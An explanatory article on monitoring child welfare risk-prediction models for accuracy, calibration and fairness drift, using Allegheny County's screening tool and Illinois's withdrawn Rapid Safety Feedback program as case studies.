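# Monitoring Child Welfare Risk Models for Changes in Accuracy and Fairness

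## How child welfare risk models work and why their performance changes

A child welfare risk model is a statistical model that uses an agency's existing records to estimate how likely a child is to experience a particular outcome. The outcome is often removal, meaning placement outside the home, within the next two years. Staff usually see a risk score, often a rank from 1 to 20, rather than the estimated probability. They weigh the score with other information they have when deciding whether to investigate a family or how closely to supervise a case.

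Agencies scored risk long before they had predictive models. StateScoop's *Why don't more child welfare agencies use predictive risk models?* dates formal risk assessment in the field to the 1990s. Most American agencies still fill in their assessments by hand, according to *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools* (2026), an issue brief from the federal Administration for Children and Families. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, began using a predictive model in its intake office in August 2016. The county Department of Human Services' web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes the model as the first tool of its kind in child welfare.

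Such models are still uncommon. A 2026 handout from Safe and Stable Futures, a group that campaigns for wider use, lists Allegheny and Northampton counties in Pennsylvania, three Colorado counties (Arapahoe, Douglas and Larimer), Los Angeles County, and Idaho, which runs a model statewide. StateScoop also lists New York City. ACLU's *Family Surveillance by Algorithm* (2021) counted agencies in at least 11 states using predictive analytics, so the more recent list is probably incomplete, or else some agencies have stopped. The federal government wants more agencies to use these models, and ACF suggests uses from hotline screening to matching children with foster carers.

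All these models are trained on past data. Families, laws, record systems and agency practice keep changing after a model is deployed, and its accuracy can change with them, sometimes more for one racial group than another. Statisticians use the term "drift" for changes after deployment in the model's inputs, in how often the outcome occurs, or in the relationship between the inputs and the outcome.

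### From the hotline call to removal

Suppose a teacher in Allegheny County calls the child abuse hotline about a seven-year-old. Teachers, police officers and other professionals make most of the calls that agencies act on: Child Trends' *Referrals to Child Welfare Agencies for Child Maltreatment Continue to Rise* puts their share of screened-in referrals in 2023 at over 70 percent. (A referral is a report of suspected abuse or neglect. Screening it in means deciding to investigate; screening it out means not investigating.)

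The county's call screener records what the teacher knows and looks up the family's earlier contact with county services. The screener then rates the child's risk and safety, each on a three-point scale, before running the risk model. *A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making in child maltreatment hotline screening* (Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues, 2018) describes this order of steps. After seeing the score, the screener consults a supervisor, and in a few cases a worker visits the family before the two make the screening decision. The score is not used after that decision, and the county withholds it from investigators so that a high score does not influence their findings.

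Pennsylvania's rules require investigation of allegations of physical or sexual abuse, but staff can decide whether to investigate "general protective services" referrals, which concern a risk of harm (Allegheny County DHS, 2024). The model helps staff make that decision.

If the county screens in the teacher's call, an investigator visits and decides whether the evidence supports the allegation. The agency may then open a case and offer services. Removing the child normally requires a court's approval. After a removal, the agency places the child with a relative, in a foster home or in a residential facility, and later considers whether the child can return home. Chor, Rodolfa and Ghani (2022), in *A Conceptual Framework for Using Machine Learning to Support Child Welfare Decisions*, point out that agencies know least about a family at the start of this sequence, where the decisions matter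 most. Los Angeles uses its model one step later than Allegheny does, to direct supervisors' attention to investigations already under way.

The numbers shrink at each stage. American agencies received 4.365 million referrals in federal fiscal year 2024, screened in 47.1 percent of them, and found 532,228 children to be victims of abuse or neglect, according to Child Welfare Monitor's *Child Maltreatment 2024* (2026).

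Allegheny's tool estimates each child's probability of removal and converts it to a rank from 1 to 20, with about five percent of children in each band. The screener sees the highest score among the children on the referral. Version 2 of the tool replaced the first version after November 2018. Under version 2, the default is to screen in a referral if the highest score is 18 or more and at least one child is 16 or under. A supervisor who disagrees must write down why. Staff see a recommendation to screen out if the highest score is 10 or less and every child is at least 12. For the remaining 72 percent of referrals, they see only the score.

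### Learning from old cases, and the two-year wait

Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019) describe in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* how they built version 2 of the tool. They started with 82,211 records, one for each child on each referral between April 2010 and July 2014, and tracked the children's outcomes until July 2016. They kept the 45,801 records in which the county had screened the child in, because the agency's decision hides most of the outcomes for the rest, a problem known as selective labels. Each record had 451 variables, including ages, allegations, earlier referrals, birth records, and time in the county jail or on juvenile probation.

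The researchers trained the model on about 70 percent of the records. They used LASSO, a form of regression that sets the weights of unhelpful variables to zero. It kept 126 variables and gave each a weight that raises or lowers a child's predicted risk. They then ran the model on the 13,577 records they had held back and compared its predictions with what had happened.

The county's public page describes the predicted outcome as the likelihood that a child will experience harm within two years. According to the technical report, Version 2 was trained to predict court-ordered removal within two years, which is used as a proxy for serious harm because an agency can count it. Vaithianathan and colleagues tested this proxy against hospital records and found that the odds of a later injury visit were 1.73 times as high for children flagged as high risk as for other children (1.41 times for Black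 children, 1.89 times for non-Black children). Removal and harm are therefore related, but not closely, and the relationship is weaker for Black children. A county can also remove fewer children in a year when just as many are harmed, and the model will then mispredict removals for reasons unrelated to danger at home.

Outcomes also take two years to confirm, because the model predicts whether a child will be removed within two years of being scored. A child who has not been removed before then may still be. In December 2026, the newest referrals with complete outcomes date from December 2024. An agency can count early removals sooner, for example within three or six months, but those are a different outcome from the one the model predicts, and children removed quickly may not resemble those removed later.

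The delay also makes the training data older. Version 2's newest training referral was from July 2014, more than four years before the model went into use. Careful testing adds to this age. Chor and colleagues recommend testing a model on cases later than those it was trained on, with a gap between the two as long as the outcome takes to observe. In their example, the outcome takes six months, so the gap is six months. With a two-year outcome, a test that finishes in December 2026 uses referrals from December 2024, and the model being tested can be trained on referrals no newer than December 2022.

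### Measuring performance with 1,000 referrals

Vaithianathan and colleagues report how version 2's high-risk flag performed on the held-back records. The table scales their percentages to 1,000 screened-in referrals. A referral counts as a removal if at least one child on it was removed from home within two years.

| | Removal | No removal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged high risk | 113 | 125 | 238 |
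| Not flagged | 98 | 664 | 762 |
| Total | 211 | 789 | 1,000 |

Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that have the outcome, 113 of 238, or 47.5 percent. (These numbers come from a table in the report, whose running text gives a slightly lower figure of around 43 percent.) Recall is the share of cases with the outcome that the model flagged, 113 of 211, or 53.6 percent. The false positive rate is the share of cases without the outcome that the model flagged, 125 of 789, or 15.8 percent. All three measures depend on where the agency sets the threshold for a flag. With a lower threshold, the model would flag some of the 98 removals it missed, but also some of the 664 families it correctly did not flag.

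The area under the curve (AUC) does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen case with the outcome scores higher than a randomly chosen case without it, with ties counting half. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. We can calculate a crude AUC from the table by treating flagged and not flagged as the only two scores. In 45 percent of pairs, only the removal case is flagged, and in 48 percent, both or neither are flagged, so the crude AUC is 0.45 plus half of 0.48, or about 0.69. Vaithianathan and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.76 using the full range of scores and counting each child separately.

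Developers quote AUC more often than any other measure, but Chor and colleagues warn against relying on it. An agency with room for 100 children in a program needs to know how many of the 100 highest-scoring children the model identified correctly, and the model with the best AUC is often not the best at that. An early AUC can also be wrong. The builders of Allegheny's first model put siblings from the same referral into both the training and the test records, which inflated the AUC because siblings tend to share an outcome. They also chose the variables using the full set of records, which inflated it further. The original report gave an AUC of 0.77 to 0.78. Chouldechova and colleagues rebuilt the model with properly separated training and test records and got 0.74. Anyone who had measured 0.74 in the field and compared it with the published figure would have wrongly concluded that the model's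 performance had declined.

Calibration is the agreement between predicted and observed rates, which neither AUC nor the table measures. If a model is well calibrated, about 30 of 100 cases given a 30 percent risk have the outcome. The simplest check is the observed-to-expected ratio, which is the number of outcomes observed in a set of cases divided by the sum of their predicted probabilities. If the model had given every flagged referral in the table a 47.5 percent risk and every other referral 12.9 percent, the expected number of removals would be 211. That matches the number observed, so the ratio would be 1. A ratio below 1 means that the model predicts too many removals, and one above 1 means that it predicts too few.

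To monitor group fairness, an agency computes these same measures separately for each group, most often by race, and compares them. Which measure it should compare depends on what a flag does to a family. If a flag brings scarce help, Chor and colleagues would compare recall, because the harm is in missing a child who needs that help. If it brings an investigation, there is a stronger case for comparing the false positive rate. When removal rates differ between groups, an agency generally cannot equalize every measure at once, so it has to choose among them and explain its choice. It also has to keep race in its records, even if the model doesn't use it, so that it can compare racial groups.

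Allegheny's results show how much the choice of measure matters. For version 2, the AUC was 0.744 for Black children and 0.774 for non-Black children, a small gap. Calibration differed much more between groups in the earlier model. In Chouldechova and colleagues' copy of that model, about 50 percent of top-scoring referrals (a score of 20) involving Black children ended in removal, compared with about 30 percent of those involving White children. A White child who scored 20 was about as likely to be removed as a Black child who scored 18. If the model had predicted a 40 percent chance of removal for every referral that scored 20, and the two groups were the same size, the observed-to-expected ratio would have been 1.25 for Black children and 0.75 for White children, but the overall ratio would have been 1.00, hiding the difference.

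Small numbers make changes in performance hard to detect. With 238 flagged referrals, chance alone can move the positive predictive value by about six percentage points in either direction. For a group that makes up a third of those referrals, the margin is nearly eleven points. A county will therefore detect a general loss of accuracy well before it can be confident of a loss confined to one group.

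### A steady AUC with failing calibration

Now suppose the agency adopts a policy of keeping more children at home with services, and removals fall by a quarter at every level of risk. The model has not changed and still flags the same 238 referrals. Removals among these fall from 113 to 85, and removals among the other 762 fall from 98 to 73.

| Measure | As tested | After removals fall by a quarter |
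|---|---|---|
| Crude AUC | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Recall | 53.6% | 53.8% |
| False positive rate | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| Positive predictive value | 47.5% | 35.7% |
| Observed-to-expected ratio | 1.00 | 0.75 |

The model now predicts a third more removals than occur, and a flag that used to be right nearly half the time is right about a third of the time. An agency that tracked only AUC and recall would miss this change. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, and a policy that lowers every family's chance of removal by the same proportion barely changes that order. A model can also predict the right total while getting worse at distinguishing higher-risk families from lower-risk ones. A monitoring plan therefore needs at least one measure of how well the scores rank families and one of how closely predicted removals match actual removals.

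### Three ways a model drifts

A model's inputs can change even when families do not. Between the development of Allegheny's first and second models, the county's source systems changed how they defined and categorized behavioral health diagnoses. The old categories in the research data no longer matched the new ones feeding the live model, and Vaithianathan and colleagues found no way to translate between them, so they dropped most of the behavioral health variables from version 2. Version 2 sets a variable to zero when its data are missing, though many categories also have a separate marker for missing data. Under a rule like that, if the affected variables stay in the model, a diagnosis filed under a new code can look the same as no diagnosis, shifting a parent's predicted risk on the day of the software change. This kind of drift is the easiest to catch because an agency can compare how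 often each field is filled in from month to month, without waiting for outcomes.

The outcome rate can change while the inputs stay the same, such as when a policy keeps more children at home. National foster care entries fell about six percent between 2022 and 2024, according to *Latest federal data show significant decline in child abuse fatalities* (2026) by NCCPR, an advocacy group that opposes needless removals. This figure does not measure how far off any one model is, because it is not a rate per child investigated and it combines places where policy moved in different directions. A model that predicted confirmed maltreatment would face a similar problem. Finkelhor and Saito (2026), in *Updated Trends in Child Maltreatment, 2024*, note that reports to agencies have risen over time while confirmed cases have declined, so the average report is now less likely to be confirmed. A change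 in removal policy shows up sooner than the two-year wait would suggest, because it affects children whom the model scored up to two years before the policy began.

The relation between inputs and outcome can also change, and this is the hardest drift to see. On December 31, 2014, Pennsylvania expanded the group of people who must report suspected abuse by law, and referrals rose across the state. Allegheny's version 2 counts a child's referrals over the past 90, 365 and 548 days. Referrals had previously come from people who were worried enough to call or from a narrower set of professionals required to report, but after the change they could also come from newly required reporters who were following the rule. The field's name and format stayed the same, but a past referral is probably weaker evidence of danger than it was. If so, a weight learned from older cases will overstate the danger.

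How much this hurt the Allegheny model is less clear. Chouldechova and colleagues saw good reason to suspect that the law had made its predictions of removal worse, but thought the harm might be limited because the family circumstances associated with removal could have stayed much the same even as calls increased. They did not yet have enough cases from after the change to find out. Rebuilding the model did not settle the question either, because version 2 was trained on referrals only up to July 2014, five months before the law took effect.

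One event can cause more than one kind of drift. The reporting law changed what an earlier referral means. It also brought in more calls, which changed how many children have an earlier referral, and it may well have lowered the share of referrals that lead to removal. An agency whose observed-to-expected ratio is 0.8 still has to work out which kinds of drift caused it, because the remedies differ.

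### Recalibrating, refitting, moving the threshold, withdrawing

Recalibration adjusts the predicted probabilities to match recent outcomes without changing the model's weights. In the example above, the agency would scale every prediction down by a quarter, which would return the observed-to-expected ratio to 1. The children would stay in the same order, so a score that only ranks them would not change. A child who scored 20 before would still score 20, and the agency would need to tell staff that this score now means a lower chance of removal. Recalibrating each racial group separately does change how children in different groups rank against each other, and Chouldechova and colleagues raised it as a possible remedy for the gap they found at the top scores.

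Refitting estimates the model's weights again from newer data. It is the natural response when the relation between inputs and outcome has changed, but the agency must wait until enough referrals from after the change have two years of follow-up. If an input has changed, the agency may also have to replace or drop variables before refitting, as Allegheny did with its diagnoses.

Moving the threshold changes which scores trigger a flag but not the predictions. Allegheny's first version flagged scores of 18 and above, the riskiest 15 percent. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a plan to lower the threshold to 16, which would flag the top 25 percent, but the county kept it at 18 when it introduced Version 2. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false positive rate, so it is a better response to a change in an agency's capacity or priorities than to a decline in the model's performance.

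Withdrawing a model means that staff stop using it, either because no adjustment would make it fit for the decision or because the agency cannot tell whether one would. Allegheny withdrew one of the two models in version 1 of its tool, the one that predicted whether a child whom the county screened out would be referred again. High scores could reflect custody disputes with frequent calls about the same issue. The model also tended to overrepresent Black children, since referral is the most racially disproportionate step in the process. Researchers compared its scores with hospital injury records and found that it added nothing to what the removal model provided, and version 2 left it out.

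## Illinois: a vendor's model that the agency could not examine

Allegheny's developers published their tool's variables and test results, and researchers who rebuilt the model could find its mistakes. Illinois bought its model from an outside vendor. George Sheldon took over the state's Department of Children and Family Services (DCFS) in 2015, after a series of child deaths, and made a program called Rapid Safety Feedback central to the reforms he promised. Eckerd, a nonprofit that ran child welfare services in Hillsborough County, Florida, had developed the program there. According to a trade publication's report on Oklahoma's pilot of the same program (GCN, 2016), Eckerd's for-profit partner, Mindshare Technology, supplied the machine learning. The main public account of what followed in Illinois, a Chicago Tribune story by Jackson and Marx (2017), put the cost to the state at $366,000.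 Miller (2017) quotes a Tribune story from that May that put it at $375,000.

Sheldon awarded the contract without competitive bids, and DCFS classified it as a grant. State investigators concluded that this let the department avoid the bidding rules and made it impossible to know whether a local company would have charged less, according to Sunshine State News' *Illinois Dumps George Sheldon's 'Failed' Predictive Analytics Program* (2017). Competitive bidding would also have given the state a chance to ask for evidence of accuracy. In its contract papers, Eckerd instead cited results in Hillsborough County, where it said it had virtually eliminated abuse-related deaths among children in its care since 2012. The Tribune found at least five children who had died under Eckerd's supervision there in 2015 and 2016. Eckerd replied that four of those deaths were natural or related to unsafe sleep,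 and that the fifth child, whose foster mother faced a murder charge, had never received a Rapid Safety Feedback assessment.

Even if Eckerd was right about all five, a low death count in one county is weak evidence about a model. Such deaths are rare enough that a county can have several years with few or none by chance, and the count doesn't show whether the children with high scores were the ones in danger.

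### What caseworkers received

The program gave a score from 1 to 100 to each child named in an abuse allegation to the state hotline. DCFS described the score as the child's risk of being killed or severely injured within two years. Death and severe injury are closer to what an agency wants to prevent than removal, the outcome used in Allegheny, but they are far rarer. DCFS data that the Tribune obtained under public records law listed more than 4,100 children with a probability of 90 percent or more, and 369 children, all under age nine, at 100 percent. Eckerd repeated both counts in its reply without disputing them.

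Some of these warnings went to private agencies that Illinois pays to work with "intact families", whose children stay at home while the family receives services. According to the Illinois DCFS Office of the Inspector General's *Report to the Governor and the General Assembly* (2018), between 20 and 30 percent of the intact family cases that DCFS gave these agencies came with a 90 percent "probability" of death or serious injury. A few came with 99 percent. The agencies' contracts did not let them decline a case, and at some agencies workers averaged as many as 18 families when they were supposed to have ten. Agencies received no extra money or lighter caseloads for high-scoring cases, and after the first month the contract provided for only one visit a month. The inspector general, Denise Kane, thought that such ratings, statistically sound or not, should have raised the question of whether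 the child was safe at home. DCFS managers seem neither to have acted on the ratings nor to have checked their accuracy.

The program had not flagged some children who died. Searchers found 17-month-old Semaj Crosby dead under a couch in April 2017, after at least ten DCFS investigations involving her household. A month later, 22-month-old Itachi Boyle died after eight investigations. Both families were already receiving intact family services. According to Kane's report, an investigator had been in Semaj's home on the day she was reported missing, and a caseworker had been there the day before. A high score would have directed attention to a family that staff were already visiting, though it might have changed what they did there.

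Sheldon's successor, Beverly Walker, ended the program in December 2017 because it "didn't seem to be predicting much." The Chronicle of Social Change inferred three reasons from the Tribune's account: the large number of alerts, the deaths the program missed and the no-bid contract.

Eckerd Connects, as the nonprofit was by then called, defended the model. It said DCFS had acknowledged multiple errors in the data it supplied, and that better data would have given different results. It also said the scores were meant for experienced reviewers trained on the model, who could reopen a case and work with the caseworker, and not for front-line staff. The complaint about data has some support. The Tribune found data entry errors in two of the fatal cases, and the Associated Press (2017) reports the Tribune's finding that the program did not link a child's investigations to those of siblings or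 other adults in the same home. A child whose household has been investigated ten times can appear to have one or two investigations if the rest are filed under other names. Route Fifty's *Illinois drops predictive analytics for at-risk children* (2017) blamed both Eckerd and DCFS.

### Testing a stated risk of 90 percent

The simplest monitoring test applies the observed-to-expected ratio to the highest scores. If N children each have a stated risk of at least 90 percent, at least 0.9N of them should have the outcome, allowing for chance variation. For 4,100 children, that is at least 3,690 expected deaths or serious injuries within two years. Counting the 369 children scored at 100 percent at their full stated risk raises this minimum to about 3,727.

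There seems to be no public count of flagged children who were later killed or seriously hurt. But the inspector general reviews the death of every child whose family had contact with DCFS in the preceding year. There were 108 such deaths in fiscal year 2017 and 97 in fiscal year 2018, according to Child Welfare Monitor's *Inspector General*. These 205 deaths include deaths from illness, accidents and suicide. Even if all of these children had scored 90 or more, deaths would make up less than 6 percent of the expected outcomes.

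The figure of 205 is probably also too high. Chapin Hall's *Systemic Challenges at Illinois DCFS Contribute to Oversight Lapses* gives a rate of 2.16 deaths from abuse or neglect per 100,000 Illinois children in 2016. With about 2.9 million children in the state, that is a little over 60 deaths a year, including children DCFS had never heard of.

This comparison has two weaknesses. The two fiscal years only roughly match the periods that the scores covered, and the inspector general's count leaves out deaths more than a year after a family's last contact with DCFS and, more importantly, nearly all serious injuries. The stated risks could be right only if the flagged children suffered about 3,500 serious injuries, or 17 for every death in the count. That is hard to believe, but only a count of injuries could rule it out. The scores of 100 percent are easier to refute, because one child with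 that score who was unharmed at the end of the two years would be enough.

DCFS could have checked the predictions in less than two years and with far fewer than 4,100 children. If the predictions were right and harm were spread evenly over the two years, about 11 of the first 100 flagged children would have died or been seriously injured within three months. Even a sample of ten would have been enough, because if each child has a 90 percent risk, the chance that five or fewer have the outcome is about one in 600. Small samples can miss a modest decline in accuracy, but they can quickly show that a claim this extreme is wrong.

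Someone could have questioned the numbers before launch. Eckerd said it had analyzed more than 150,000 cases. If 205 of those ended in death, the average risk was about 0.14 percent. To raise a child's estimated risk from 0.14 to 90 percent, a pattern in the records would have to be about 6,600 times as common among children who die as among children who don't. Even if there were also ten serious injuries for every death, the pattern would have to be about 600 times as common among harmed children as among others. Allegheny's high-risk flag is 3.4 times as common among referrals that end in removal as among other referrals (53.6 percent against 15.8 percent). The outcomes and thresholds differ, but it is very unlikely that hotline and case records could support thousands of predictions at 90 percent for an event this rare.

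### Probabilities, ranks or something else

All of this assumes that a score of 90 was meant as a 90 percent probability. If it was a rank, the test does not apply, because a child can be in the riskiest tenth of cases and still be very unlikely to die.

The scores do not look like ordinary percentile ranks either. If Eckerd had ranked the 150,000 cases from 1 to 100, with an equal number at each score, about 16,500 would have scored 90 or more and 1,500 would have scored 100. Instead, about 4,100 scored 90 or more and 369 scored 100. Eckerd described these groups as less than 3 percent and less than a quarter of one percent of its cases, while The Chronicle of Social Change put the larger group at about 2 percent of the children assessed. The scores could still have been ranks against another group, such as the cases used to build the model.

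Eckerd said a score represented how closely a child matched a historical data set of children who had died or suffered severe maltreatment. So the numbers were similarity scores, and the word "probability" on the DCFS computer portal was wrong. Eckerd called the wording confusing and said it had corrected the wording as soon as someone pointed it out, but by then caseworkers had been reading the scores as forecasts. Eckerd did not say in its reply whether the children in the data set were from Illinois or Florida.

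A similarity score can still be useful if it ranks the children at highest risk near the top, and an agency can test that too. About 2.7 percent of cases scored 90 or more. If the score were unrelated to the risk of death, five or six of the 205 children who died would have been in that group. If 40 had been, the group would have had seven times the average risk of death, even though the other 165 deaths fell outside it. Two widely reported deaths without a high score therefore don't show whether the model was useful. Walker told the Tribune that the program wasn't predicting "any of the bad cases", which suggests that few, if any, of the 205 children had scored 90 or more, but a count was needed to confirm it.

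DCFS could also have used the count to choose a remedy. If 40 of the 4,100 flagged children had died, recalibration would have replaced "90 percent" with a risk of death of about 1 percent, which could have given a reviewer reason to reread a file. If only five or six had died, relabeling the scores would not have helped. Illinois withdrew the model without publishing such a count. That was defensible, since the agency could not tell whether the scores meant anything. DCFS kept Eckerd's training in case review, which a team of 15 staff and three supervisors was using to look for the most dangerous cases among about 2,700 intact family cases. Eckerd said at the time that agencies in seven other states were using variants of the model.

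### Secrecy, complexity and the lack of checks

DCFS could have found that the scores were wrong without seeing any of Eckerd's code. The scores were in the agency's own child-tracking data, which is where the Tribune got them, and an analyst could have matched them to the inspector general's database of child deaths. Illinois has nonetheless become a standard example in arguments against "black box" models, and Chor and colleagues cite it as a cautionary one. The argument is that the agency could not know the scores were wrong because the vendor kept its method private and the agency could not see how the model produced them.

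"Black box" can mean a model whose code is secret, one that is too complex for anyone to follow, or one that nobody checks. These problems often occur together but have different solutions.

Secrecy makes it hard to find out why a model fails. In Illinois, the cause could have been data entry errors, missing links between siblings, historical data that did not resemble Illinois families, or a scoring scale unrelated to probability. DCFS could have fixed the first two, and it began looking at how it indexes and links investigations. The vendor controlled the other two, and an outsider cannot tell how much each cause contributed. Morisy (2016), in *Illinois Department of Children and Family Services Eckerd Rapid Safety Feedback*, asked the state for the software, its training data, any validation studies and its five most recent sets of inputs and outputs. The state sent a response letter and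 redacted copies of two years' contracts.

Publishing the code helps less when a model is too complex to follow. Developers can add explanations of individual scores, but a correct explanation can still mislead. MIT News describes this problem in Sibyl, a set of displays that researchers designed to explain risk scores to call screeners. Three past referrals can lower a child's score if the average child in the data has more than three. A screener who sees this may decide that the model is broken when it is working as designed. A sensible-looking explanation can presumably also make a badly calibrated score more convincing. Neither mistake affects a comparison of scores with outcomes, which works the same way however complex the model is.

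Staff can also use a model without knowing what is in it, even if it is public and fairly simple. For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) interviewed nine call screeners and four supervisors in Allegheny County and watched most of them at work. Although the county had published the model's documentation and the tool had been in use for about five years, most of the staff knew very little about how it worked or what data it used, and one screener asked the interviewer to explain it. The county had deliberately told them little because it worried that they would adjust what they entered to get the score they wanted.

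Staff developed their own theories about what affected the scores, partly by running a referral with and without a particular relative and comparing the results. Many of their guesses were right. But some staff thought that welfare records were raising scores, although the model had stopped using those records in November 2018. Some also believed that adding people to a report always raised the score, but the model gives the number of children a negative weight.

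This matters for monitoring because staff may be the first to notice strange scores. One supervisor saw a referral's score drop from 14 to 7 on a rerun with no apparent change in the inputs. The cause could have been a software fault or an update to a record that the supervisor could not see, and someone who does not know which data the model uses cannot distinguish between the two. Staff could send comments to the people who maintained the tool, but Kawakami and colleagues found that some had given up because the replies mostly explained why the score was right. Under these conditions, even a published model can drift without anyone in the office recognizing it, and the county would have to find the change in its data.

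### What a contract has to secure

An agency that buys a model can monitor it even if the vendor keeps its code private, as long as the contract gives the agency the records and rights it needs.

| The agency needs | What it can then do |
|---|---|
| Every score, with its date, the child's identifier and the wording that staff saw | Compare predictions with outcomes, overall and by racial group |
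| The inputs behind each score, as they stood when the model ran | Find blank fields and missing sibling links, and explain a score that changes on a rerun |
| A dated history of changes to the model, thresholds and labels | Separate a change in families from a change in the software |
| The right to run its own test cases and to bring in outside evaluators | Change one input at a time, or compare two versions on the same cases |
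| The right to publish the results | Let courts, families and other states that use the same model see how well it works |

Saving the inputs at the time of scoring is the easiest of these to overlook. Agencies often correct and merge records, so an analyst who pulls a child's file two years later may see sibling links that were missing when the model ran. The analyst will then think the model had more information than it did.

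The contract also has to define the outcome precisely enough that cases can be counted. If the outcome is "death or serious injury", the contract has to specify which injuries qualify and which records will show them. The contract should also state whether a score is a probability, a rank or a measure of similarity, and require the same description on the screen that staff use.

These rights have to outlast the contract. A child whom the Illinois model scored in November 2017 would not have had a complete two-year outcome until November 2019, nearly two years after Walker decided to drop the program. If a vendor stores the scores and inputs and deletes them when the contract ends, the agency loses the last two years of evidence on whether the model worked.

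## Allegheny County: when the data feeding the model changed

Allegheny County had most of what Illinois lacked. It saved its scores, published its methods and gave outside researchers the data to check the scores against the methods. Staff still saw some wrong scores in the tool's first year, because the live system fed the model different data from what its builders had used. Since the launch, the county has changed the model, its inputs or the rules for using it at least five times.

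| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| August 2016 | Version 1 goes into use. Staff see a score only if a child on the referral already has a county record. |
| December 2016 | A county record for any child or adult on the referral is now enough. |
| End of November 2018 | Version 2 replaces version 1, with new variables and new high-risk and low-risk rules. |
| January 2019 | The county updates the model after a change in the available data. |
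| July 2019 | Version 3 goes into use. |
| October 2019 | The low-risk rule expands to cover more families. |

Most of the later dates come from *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (2024) by Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, the last two of whom helped build the tool. That paper puts the switch to version 2 in November 2018, while Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019) puts it in December. The county's statistics for version 1 end on November 29, so the two dates are probably only days apart.

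### Which families received a score

When the tool went live, the county displayed a score only if at least one child on the referral already had an identifying number in county records. It wanted to avoid scores based only on the details of the call and the family's neighborhood. But newborns often have no such number, so staff could see no score for a family even when the parents had long records of their own. Infants have the highest rates of maltreatment and death, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019), so the rule left out many of the families for whom a score mattered most. The county soon decided that the rule was too restrictive, and after November 30, 2016, it displayed a score if any child or adult on the referral had a number.

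Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019) evaluated the tool for the county in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* and left those four months out of every analysis. The families without scores were not a random sample, so any difference between this period and the periods around it could have come from the rule rather than the tool. Anyone monitoring the scores would have had the same problem. Families with new babies began to receive scores in December, which could have changed the average score that month even if the calls had not changed.

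A monthly count of unscored referrals, split by the age of the youngest child, would have exposed the problem within weeks. That count will not fall to zero under any rule, because the county does not score families when it knows only basic facts about them, such as age, sex and address. In April 2017, about 10 percent of incoming referrals still had no score for this reason, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019).

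### Zeros from the live database

The tool gathers its inputs by querying county databases while the screener is working on the referral. In version 1, some of these queries wrongly returned zero. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the values the live system had used with values recalculated later and found mismatches in many fields. Some arose because a family's file changes as a case develops. For example, staff may name a different person as the perpetrator. Others came from the faulty queries, which could make a parent with several earlier cases appear to have none.

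The county describes a coding mistake that fits this pattern. Developers had set some variables to read from the finalized tables, but the records for a new call were still in temporary tables. Counting records in a table they have not yet reached gives zero. The county does not say this mistake caused the errors that De-Arteaga and colleagues studied, but it seems a likely explanation.

The county had tested the system before launch. Researchers scored the same historical records in their own environment and in the county's data warehouse to check that the warehouse ran the model correctly. However, historical records are complete and already in their final tables, so this test could not have revealed a fault that affects only records still being entered.

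The tool's design also made errors hard to trace and fix. It initially called for about 1,000 variables, each with its own script, so analysts who found a mistake in one calculation had to correct every similar script separately. The system saved too few intermediate steps for analysts to trace a value back to its source. Rebuilding about six years of past inputs took almost two weeks of continuous computing.

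The public record is vague about how long the fault lasted and how many scores it affected. De-Arteaga and colleagues used data from August 2016 to December 2017 but did not say when the fault began or ended. In a 2024 research summary, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services placed the fault in the tool's first year. None of these sources gives a percentage of scores affected, but De-Arteaga and colleagues found that the displayed score was most often equal or very close to the correct one, and Rittenhouse and colleagues wrote that the fault affected only a small fraction of referrals.

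### How screeners responded

The fault created an accidental experiment because staff were making real decisions with some incorrect scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues studied 11,802 referrals involving 27,575 child records, excluding referrals that the law required the county to investigate and those linked to open investigations. Under version 1, a removal score of 18 or more triggered a "mandatory" screen-in, which staff could override only with a supervisor's approval. Staff screened in 66 percent of the cases labeled mandatory, but only 57 percent of those given that label by mistake.

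Staff did better with scores that were too low. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they screened in almost 60 percent of the cases whose correct score was higher, compared with about 30 percent of the others. Investigators, who do not see the scores, then opened more than half of the cases they investigated in the first group and 15 percent of those in the second. Cases that should have carried the mandatory label had about the same chance of investigation whatever score staff saw, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low.

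Screeners had heard the details of the call and could open the underlying records, which were still correct. They had also done the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues wondered whether staff hired after the launch would do as well. That question matters more now, after ten years of use, because many current screeners have presumably never worked without the tool.

The results may also overstate how well staff corrected the errors. Staff still screened in 57 percent of families mistakenly labeled mandatory, well above the overall rate of about 45 percent, although many of those families probably had fairly high correct scores too. Below the top scores, staff screened in families whose scores were too high about as often as families whose scores were right.

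The "correct" scores may also reflect hindsight, because the researchers calculated them from later records. If staff screened a family in and the investigation added information to the family's file, the recalculated score could have risen as a result, making staff look more perceptive than they were. De-Arteaga and colleagues thought that natural changes in the files probably affected scores less than the false zeros did.

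When screeners compensate for wrong scores, they can also hide a fault from managers, because the agency's decisions and outcomes may look normal while the model's inputs are broken. In a Hornby Zeller Associates survey for the county, nearly three-quarters of screeners said they occasionally saw a score that seemed inaccurate, and another 11 percent said they often did. But they saw only the score, not the values behind it, so they could not tell that many of the odd scores might have the same cause. De-Arteaga and colleagues thought that displaying the inputs might have helped staff find the fault. It might also have persuaded staff to trust the displayed values and stop checking the original records.

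### Benefit records and diagnosis codes

Besides the faulty queries, which misread correct records, the county had to deal with changes in the records themselves. While version 1 was in use, the new behavioral health categories made some variables much more common, and others much less common, than they had been in the data used to set their weights. Analysts had to find these shifts by hand. The county later wrote that its initial quality checks "were not sufficient" and that the tool should have had automatic detection from the start. In 2019 the county was building software to track each variable over time and send an alert if its values changed significantly.

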